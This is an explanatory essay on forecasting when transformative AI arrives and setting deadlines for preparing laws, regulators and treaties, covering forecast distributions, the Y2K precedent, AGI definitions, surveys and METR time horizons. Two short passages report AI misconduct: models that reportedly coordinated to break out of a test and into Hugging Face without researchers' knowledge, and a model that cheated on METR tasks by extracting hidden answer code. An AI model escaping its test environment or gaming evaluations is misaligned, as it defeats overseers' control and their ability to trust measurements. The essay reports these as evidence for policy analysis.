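# Setting deadlines for preparing institutions before transformative AI

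## What a preparation deadline claims

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Many people still think that laws, regulators, treaties and public services should be ready before it does, and some set a deadline, either as a date or as a number of years. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan, contains measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more powerful than humans) for 20 years.

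Numbers like these tend to reach the public as "we have N years", which can express three different claims. Someone who says "we have ten years" may be predicting that the technology will arrive in ten years. They may instead mean that institutions need ten years to prepare, a requirement that could be true even if the technology never came. Or they may be setting a target of finishing the preparations within ten years.

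Different evidence bears on each. AI trends and forecasters' opinions matter for the prediction. The requirement depends on how long legislatures, agencies and treaty conferences take, which facts about computer chips can't settle. A target is a decision, so it is neither true nor false. People can meet it or miss it, but they can only argue about whether it was sensible to set.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set this sort of target when he made 2026 the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In November 2026 the states that met in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark counted this as the 14th year of talk, so the missed deadline is some evidence about how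 long such treaties take, though it does not refute any forecast about weapons. Three days later, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) that Guterres wanted a global framework for AI risks within a year.

Some statements fall between these kinds. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development of superintelligence should stretch over "maybe a decade or so", and Kokotajlo said that delay gives society more time to prepare. A decade is the pace of development they favour. To show that preparation requires a decade, someone would have to name the preparations and show that they take that long.

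The numbers can also conflict. If the technology arrives in five years and institutions need eight to prepare, changing the target doesn't close the gap. Planners can attempt less, work faster, or try to delay the technology. Saying "we have N years" hides the conflict because people easily mistake one of these numbers for another, so a ministry that needs eight years can come to believe it has eight.

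### Dates, lead times and lopsided forecasts

The arrival date is the date on which AI crosses a stated threshold, and it means little without that threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116.

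In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets his threshold at the point where AI is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones. He chose this point because he thinks that, for many purposes, people want their plans to produce results before then, and that plans that mature later are likely to be seriously disrupted.

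The preparation window is the time between now and the arrival date of transformative AI. Lead time is how long a given preparation takes, from the decision to begin until it works. A deadline is the date by which the preparation should be complete. A preparation is feasible if its lead time is no longer than the window, so judging feasibility requires an estimate of the window's length.

Forecasters cannot confidently name the date when transformative AI will arrive, so they use a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 100%. The figures below are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical of real AI forecasts.

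| Years from now | Chance of arrival in each year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 38% |
| 5 | 12% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 4% | 70% |
| 11 to 30 | 1% | 90% |
| 31 to 70 | 0.25% | 100% |

The most likely single year of arrival, called the mode or peak, is year 3, but the chance that the technology has arrived by the end of that year is only 25%. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of year 5. A percentile is the date by which the forecast gives a stated chance of arrival, so the median is the 50th percentile. The 10th percentile is the end of year 2 and the 90th is the end of year 30. The span between them is the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on each side.

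The mean, found by multiplying each year by its probability and adding the results, is about 12.5 years, more than twice the median. Most of the difference comes from the last row of the table, which holds a tenth of the probability but contributes about five of the 12.5 years because its dates are so distant. If that last tenth were a hundred years later, the mean would rise to 22.5 years, while the peak, the median and the 80% interval would stay the same. The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, while the mean also depends on how far away that probability lies. The peak, median and mean coincide in a symmetrical distribution with one peak, but this one has a long right tail because arrival cannot come earlier than now and can come very late.

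Two governments could use this same forecast and set deadlines with very different chances of being met in time. A government that planned to be ready at the peak year would finish before the technology arrived about three times in four. One that planned for the mean would be late nearly three times in four, since the chance of arrival by the end of year 12 is 72%. Ord adds that a listener who hears "4 years" will understand something like three to five, however wide the underlying distribution is.

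### The argument in four premises

A deadline for preparing institutions is the conclusion of an argument that needs four premises, but the people who announce deadlines rarely spell the argument out.

1. An identifiable event ends the useful time for preparing.
2. Forecasters can estimate the date of that event closely enough.
3. Planners know which preparations are necessary and how long each one takes.
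4. Planners know the costs of being late and of being early well enough to fix a safety margin.

Institutions should therefore be ready by a date D, which is the estimated date of the event minus a safety margin, and should begin preparing by D minus the lead time. If the estimated date is 2040, the safety margin three years and the lead time eight, then D is 2037 and work must start by 2029. The difficulty is in estimating these three inputs.

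Without premise 1, there is no date to count back from. Preparation might stay useful after the AI arrives, lose its value gradually, or stop being useful at a different time for each task. It might still be better to prepare sooner, but that doesn't set a deadline. The case for the premise is strongest for particular tasks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine a period in which AI that can do research drives a century of technological progress in a few years. They argue that agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions are feasible only if people work on them before that period begins. They also accept that aligned superintelligence (superintelligence that does what people intend) could solve some of the later problems. So premise 1 may hold for a power-sharing treaty but fail for a question that people could safely leave until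 they have better advisers, and a single deadline for "institutions" would hide that difference.

Without premise 2, the calculation gives a different answer for each arrival date a planner picks. With the invented forecast, an eight-year lead time and no safety margin, counting back from the mean leaves more than four years before work must begin, but counting back from the median shows that it should have begun three years ago. If a programme starts today, there is a 62% chance that the technology will arrive by the time the programme finishes. Given this kind of uncertainty, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios and to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AI will arrive.

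Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive weakens the case for a precise deadline, but it doesn't justify waiting, because an early arrival would be no less dangerous. Ord compares an official who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Without premise 3, planners may know when they must be ready but not when to start, or whether the starting date has already passed. Lead times can also have a minimum that money and urgency do not shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine was held almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the US Food and Drug Administration has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Lead time matters most when the window is short. Sarma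 and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and some credible forecasters put it one to four years away. Sarma and colleagues concede that if those forecasters are right, events may overtake much of the institutional preparation.

Premise 4 supplies the safety margin. Without it, D falls on the estimated arrival date, and if that estimate is a median, there is an even chance of being late. Few people would accept those odds for a catastrophe. Being early has drawbacks too, such as rules written for a technology that turns out differently, or money that had better uses. Unlike the other premises, this one depends partly on values. Two officials who accept the same forecast and lead time can defend different deadlines if only one of them thinks a late treaty is worse than a bad one.

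### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem is about as favourable a case as a deadline can get. In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected the flaw to disappear as owners replaced their hardware and software, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). The flaw persisted, and a computer that reads "00" as 1900 can make errors in anything that depends on a date.

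Everyone knew when 1999 would end and that the task was to find, correct and test the faulty code. The first two premises therefore hold, with a small qualification. A program would fail when it first processed a date in 2000, which for many firms happened before the new year, as Brown and Campbell (1999) note in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a report for the US Commerce Department. It was still unclear how long the repairs would take across a whole economy (premise 3) and what the consequences of being late would be (premise 4).

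US spending on Y2K repairs began as early as 1995, decades after two-digit years became common in software, and peaked at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. Brown and Campbell put the total at roughly $100 billion, or $365 for every US resident. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) reports that the federal government had spent about $8 billion of that. William Daley, the Commerce Secretary, said that doing nothing would have cost far more.

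In February 1999, with about ten months left, the Senate Special Committee judged that the country should have started preparing earlier. Over 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address the year 2000 problem. If a doctor's office had needed the years that large organisations were spending, it would already have been too late to start. But in November, Brown and Campbell expected that failures in small firms and in health care would have limited effects beyond the businesses concerned, and that those businesses could fix them quickly once they found them. Repairing systems after they failed was therefore a tolerable plan for a small firm, but not for a power grid. The latest sensible time to start varied widely, even though everyone faced the same date.

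Estimates of the cost of failure varied even more. The economist Edward Yardeni put the odds of a year-long recession, on the scale of 1973–74, at 60%. Speakers at a forum that Stanford University reported on in May 1998 doubted that this would happen but would not rule it out. Eighteen months later, Brown and Campbell expected no more than a transient effect on growth. The price of the repairs was also uncertain. The Stanford report gave worldwide estimates starting at $600 billion, whereas Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*, written afterwards, puts it at about $300 billion to $500 billion.

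When the date passed without a crisis, people began to argue about whether the work had been necessary. *Y2K Aftermath*, the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends both the effort and the expense because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had made the risks of inaction look too dire for anything less. This argument defends the decision given what people knew at the time, but they may still have spent too much. The committee itself reported that embedded chips had failed far less often than predicted.

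A House subcommittee likewise concluded that the federal money was not wasted, citing heavy spending by private companies. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) remarks that the members did not really know whether some of the money had been wasted and would probably never investigate. Corporate spending is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Brown and Campbell had expected firms in concentrated markets to find out what their competitors were doing and copy it defensively. If they did, a hundred large budgets may reflect fewer than a hundred independent judgements of the risk. Slate complains that the Senate's final report avoids inquiring deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that no other agency has investigated since.

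## Which event the deadline refers to

Planners have to choose which event an AI deadline refers to, whereas the calendar fixed the event in the year 2000 problem. A plan to be ready "before AGI" doesn't settle this, because AGI can be defined in several ways. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions of AGI and closely related ideas. One requires AI that can do most economically valuable work, another requires AI that automates nearly all AI research, and a third requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which forecasters often interpret as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

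### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once any AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. Social transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

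A survey by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities suggests how far apart the stages could be. The researchers asked 69 economists about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and acts with the independence of a chief executive. On average, the economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force in 2030, down from about 61.9%, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. That would be the lowest level in more than five decades, but a fall of only 2.6 percentage points in a world with AI that most definitions would count as AGI.

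The economists may be underrating the effect, and the scenario also measures jobs in the same year as capability, so it can include only the first job losses. Output might react sooner. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that the fastest scenarios could push economic growth to levels not seen since the Second World War. A finance ministry and an employment service could therefore face the effects of the same technology at different times.

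### How much the definition moves the date

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gives median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates refer to what is feasible, whether or not anyone deploys the machines. AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues treat the survey as a direct measure of the gap between capability and deployment, since they say full automation also requires economic deployment, but the published definitions don't support that reading.

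An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, full automation of occupations should already be feasible. Yet the researchers dated full automation 69 years later than such machines. The gap therefore suggests that researchers' dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, and it is poor evidence of how long firms would take to adopt the machines.

The gap persisted in the next survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the medians as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. It adds that AI Impacts doesn't know why the two are so far apart, though differences in definition and wording may explain some of the gap.

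AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations and arrives at 2073. It also notes that people report the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. Someone who has heard only the date for tasks, 2047, has the earlier of two answers from the same profession, 26 years before the pooled date.

Cautious planners may care more about the early dates than about the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027, and the same chance of all occupations being automatable by 2037. The two wordings produce dates ten years apart here, compared with 69 years at the median. The ten-year gap still matters, because a programme that starts in 2026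 and takes eight years would finish three years before the later date but seven years after the earlier one.

Other forecasters name other events. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has one question on "weakly general AI" and another on the first general AI system, which has a harder test that includes robotics. Its question list of July 2026 gave August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, because someone must eventually resolve each question, and that requires a narrow target.

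The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a demanding definition, under which AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for such AI as 2050, if it arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance that it arrives before 2100 is 80%. A forecaster who held both views would give only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, so readers who overlook the condition will think the forecast is earlier than it is.

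Toby Ord's essay for Forethought gives four more individual forecasts: his own and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Event | Forecaster | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users | 2028 |
| AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo | 2030 |
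| AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does | Patel | 2032 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | 2032 |
| AI that is doubling the rate of progress and could take over if its goals conflicted with human ones | Ord | 2038 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2024 survey | 2042 |
| Full automation of remote work | Erdil | 2045 |
| AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
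| All occupations can be automated | AI researchers, 2024 survey | 2098 |

Definitions don't account for the whole 70-year spread, because the forecasters also differ. Kokotajlo's event looks harder than Patel's, yet he puts it two years earlier. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation, using the same data and definition, often reach very different conclusions. The effect of the definition is clearer when the same forecasters date different events. Changing the event moves the date by four years on Metaculus and by 56 years among the surveyed researchers.

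### A cloud without an edge

Ord disagrees with commentators who conclude that terms like AGI are useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can see that the peak rises above the clouds. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens until they can see only a few metres ahead, and then it thins. There is no step at which they enter the cloud, but at some point they are inside it and later they are above it. Knowing this in advance was useful, because it led them to rope themselves together for the poor visibility and bring cameras for the view from the top.

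This is a good defence of the concept, but it helps less with setting a deadline. Ord says the idea was more useful to the hikers on the ground than in the debatable zone at the edge, and he thinks AI is already starting to enter that zone. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current frontier AI should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. A planner with four years can't base a useful calculation on a threshold if people could argue for three years about whether it has been crossed, though the same argument would matter little to a planner with thirty.

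Ord's own threshold, after which he expects plans to be disrupted, comes later in AI's development, and he defines it only loosely. By then AI might be able to take over from humanity, or have doubled the rate of technological progress, or have made half of all people permanently unemployable. That is probably precise enough for someone deciding whether to start a research field or train for a new career.

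A deadline for preparing institutions depends on which event it refers to, because AI's ability to take over and mass unemployability belong to different stages. The ability to take over could exist inside one company before anybody outside knew, while mass unemployability is a social change that employment statistics would probably show coming. A government could have years left before one of these and no time before the other. Transformative AI would also disrupt some institutions more than others. A benefits agency would presumably still want a fast, reliable payment system after transformative AI arrived, and perhaps need it more, whereas a treaty between states that no longer hold the balance of power might be worth nothing.

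### Uneven skills and slow diffusion

A single arrival date makes more sense if AI becomes good at most things at about the same time, which it hasn't so far. Sarma and colleagues report an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to score AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with critical deficits in areas such as long-term memory. An overall score like this can rise steadily without showing how good AI is at the specific skill a regulator needs to worry about.

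Newer systems' abilities are still uneven. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now assists with or carries out major parts of AI research, but that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The public seems to expect something similar. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Workers may know better than forecasters what their jobs involve, or they may find it easier to imagine AI replacing a scientist than replacing them. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the discovery and over half expected AI to be able to do that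 much of their work. They know the technology well, but AI is also unusually well suited to their business.

Sarma and colleagues respond to this unevenness by basing each field's timing on the evidence most relevant to it. The timing of security measures should depend on capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely deployed. Labour and education policy can respond to observed economic effects, which leave more time to watch and adjust. This approach has no single date, and it relies on those effects developing slowly enough for people to adjust.

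In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, takes decades. Someone has to turn an invention into a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work to benefit from it. A more capable model does not automatically speed up that second step at a hospital, for example. Sarma and colleagues cite their essay, among other work, for the history of electricity in US manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. If AI follows that pattern, a labour ministry could still have most of its preparation time left when transformative capability arrives.

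AI may spread faster than electric power did. Factories had to install electric motors, while a software company can offer a new model to customers everywhere almost at once through the cloud. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. But people can use ChatGPT without their work having been reorganised around it, so the user figure is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor.

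The AI companies are a better test, because they have changed how they work. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts it above 90% by November. By then, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much work AI does, which is easier to increase than the value of the results. Even so, these companies went from using AI marginally to depending on it heavily in under two years. They are also about the easiest workplaces to convert, because their users are experts, their output is digital and few outside rules govern how they write code. So diffusion need not take decades everywhere, but these figures don't show that courts or hospitals would move at the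 same speed.

### Cyber capability before agreement on AGI

Slow diffusion doesn't protect against harms that can occur before AI is widely adopted. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. According to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to gain access to the open internet. The agents could do this before any economy had reorganised itself around them, because they needed only the capability and a gap in the test's safeguards.

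Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as Critical for cyber capability, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era. No one could settle whether it did, because people still disagreed about what would count as AGI. The disagreement made no practical difference to a security agency. An agency that had planned to be ready by 2032, Metaculus's date for the first general AI system, would have been six years late for an attack that had already happened.

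That summer, an employment service had reason to prepare but no comparable sign that its deadline had passed. According to Futurism, the median economist expected labour force participation to fall by 1.6% over five years, and the economists thought the scenario with the steeper fall, to 59.3%, was unlikely. OpenAI's classification and the break-in do show that dangerous capability can come well before general capability, as Sarma and colleagues had warned in April. They don't show that widespread damage had begun, because the classification is a company's judgement of its own product and the break-in was a single incident during a test.

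### When one date is enough

A shared deadline makes the most sense if the harm begins suddenly and reaches many institutions at once. Automated AI research is the most plausible such event. If AI systems could build better AI systems, each generation might speed up the next. New capabilities in security, biology and office work could then arrive so close together that governments would have no time to prepare for them one at a time. In that case, a legislature, a health regulator and a treaty conference would all do well to set their deadlines by counting back from the automation of AI research, even though none of them regulates that research.

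The automation of AI R&D may not be far off. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. By some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. It is much less certain that an abrupt acceleration would follow. The tasks at which AI still fails could hold back the rest, in which case the capabilities would reach different fields years apart.

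Even with "automated AI research", people could argue about the date, much as they do with AGI. Anthropic measures automation on a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and its work is spread over several of them at once. But if the acceleration is fast, the disputed dates would be only months apart, which is a tolerable margin for a treaty that took eight years to negotiate.

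Where harm builds gradually, or reaches different fields at different times, premise 1 holds only for one preparation at a time. A cyber defence agency needs to be ready before any system has the dangerous capability. A medical regulator may have until hospitals start using AI widely, and a retraining programme until employers start cutting jobs. A government that sets one date for all of them has to use the earliest, and pay for the others to be ready before anyone needs them.

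## How arrival dates are forecast

Once planners have chosen an event, they need a date for it. Forecasters survey experts, pool predictions online, compare computers with brains, extend trends or simulate AI research. Each method combines measurements with judgements, and the judgements can change the forecast by years.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, whose surveys produced the 2042 and 2098 medians, asks researchers for dates in two ways. Some name the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event. Others are given fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the chance that it happens within each. Those given fixed periods tend to put the event later, although the two sets of answers should agree. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

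Each person gives only three answers, so the survey's organisers fit a curve to them to get a full forecast. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at the present and can have a long right tail, and choose the version that passes closest to the three points. Then, for each future year, they take the mean of everyone's chance of arrival by that year. The survey's median date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the mean is 50% and the survey's median date would be 2040, even though two of the three think the event will probably come later.

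A survey measures only what researchers believe. The respondents judge the date, and the organisers choose the wording, the curve fitted to the answers and the way of averaging. The average also hides enormous disagreement. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought describes pooled forecasts with 80% intervals that run from years to centuries. Vague definitions can't explain all of this disagreement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. This question is about as clear as such questions get, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

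Researchers' forecasts also change quickly. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, while the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Survey results can be out of date by the time a ministry reads them. AI Impacts collected the answers behind the 2042 date in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. For the best models, that length rose from about an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in March 2026, after the survey answers were collected but before they were published.

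### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, each user enters a complete probability distribution over dates and can change it at any time. The site averages all users' latest forecasts into a single distribution, giving more weight to recent ones. People quote the median of this distribution. Fixed written criteria determine when the event has happened. The forecasts otherwise depend on users' judgement, though they can respond to news much faster than an annual survey.

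Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was about 2070. Ord cites a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on which the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, which would put the date near 2030. By early 2026 the forecast had moved later, to about 2033, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. These figures are rounded and may not all come from the same question, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But other forecasters also moved to later dates in 2025. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November.

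These changes in the forecasts are large compared with most lead times. An agency that needed eight years to prepare and relied on Metaculus would have planned in 2020 to start in 2062. By early 2026, the same calculation gave a start date of 2025, which had already passed.

Pooling forecasts cancels out errors only if people make different ones. Metaculus users can see the pooled forecast and mostly read the same news, so they may well make the same errors. Prediction markets that use real money pay people for accuracy, but Sarma and colleagues point out that bettors on a distant event can't get their money back until the question resolves. Few people trade on such questions, and a rich participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price.

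### Comparing computers with brains

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive from the computation needed to train it. Cotra first estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain. She used this to estimate the computation needed for training, based on several reference points, or anchors, including the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and the computation in the whole of evolution. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. In the model, transformative AI becomes possible in the year when somebody can afford the training run. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and her median was about 2050.

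The anchors are far apart. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second, her central guess, performs about 10^24 in 30 years, while her anchor for evolution is about 10^41. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, each power of ten takes 1.3 to 1.7 years, so the 17 powers of ten between these anchors would take 22 to 28 years. Engineers can measure chip prices and the size of training runs, but they can't measure which anchor is right or whether matching the brain's computation would be enough.

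Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) added a feedback loop, in which AI does part of the research that produces better AI. The model uses hardware prices and training efficiency, which people can track. It also uses the rate at which AI can take over researchers' tasks, which largely determines the result and which Davidson had to estimate by judgment. Under a wide range of assumptions, the change from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that fully replaces researchers could take a few years instead of decades. Institutions would have that long to prepare after the first clear sign of acceleration.

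Both models are now mainly of historical interest. Algorithms and computing power improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and later analyses using such models with updated trends gave dates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated either model.

### Fitting a time horizon

Trend extrapolation forecasts from what AI systems have already done. METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

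METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

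chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a 30-minute task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) notes that the curve's two parameters are too few to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at short tasks.

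METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried linear growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fit the data up to March 2025 much worse.

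AI agents' success rates and most of the human times are measured, but several steps also rely on judgement. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by more than half, mostly because the tasks had changed. The new set has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

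Staff also have to decide which successes count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) warned that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated attempts to cheat.

The largest judgement in the forecast is which year to start the trend from. With the enlarged set of tasks, the horizon doubles every 196 days if the line starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the older tasks and got about 210 days for the long run, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Progress seems to have sped up, but the record doesn't show whether the faster rate will last. Forecasters who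 attribute the speed-up to a one-off increase in training on coding tasks will expect a return to the older rate, while those who think AI has begun to speed up its own development will expect the faster rate to continue.

### From 16 hours to a year of work

In March 2026 METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month of about 167 hours is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7.0 doublings away. The forecast date for each horizon is March 2026 plus the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

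The fast rate in the table is METR's 89 days. The slow rate is 207 days, which lies between METR's and Greenblatt's long-run figures. The other starting values are the ends of METR's statistical interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 and 55 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 16 hours | 207 days | February 2028 | February 2030 |
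| 8.5 hours | 89 days | April 2027 | February 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | 207 days | August 2028 | August 2030 |
| 55 hours | 89 days | August 2026 | June 2027 |
| 55 hours | 207 days | February 2027 | February 2029 |

Starting from 16 hours, the forecast date ranges from January 2027 to February 2030, depending only on the choice of threshold and growth rate. Raising the threshold from a month of work to a year adds ten months at the fast rate and two years at the slow one. Switching from the fast rate to the slow one adds 13 months to the date for the month threshold and 27 months to the date for the year threshold. Uncertainty about the starting value gives each date a range of eight months at the fast rate and 18 months at the slow one, so the whole table covers four years. The earliest date in the table, August 2026, has already passed, but METR's tasks couldn't show whether a model had reached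 the month threshold by then because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A planner cares about an event such as the automation of AI research, but nothing in particular happens when the time horizon reaches 167 or 2,000 hours. Someone has to guess which horizon corresponds to the event. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for the full automation of coding used to require an 80% time horizon of three years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that he cut this to one year in the spring of 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about five months at the fast rate and 11 months at the slow one.

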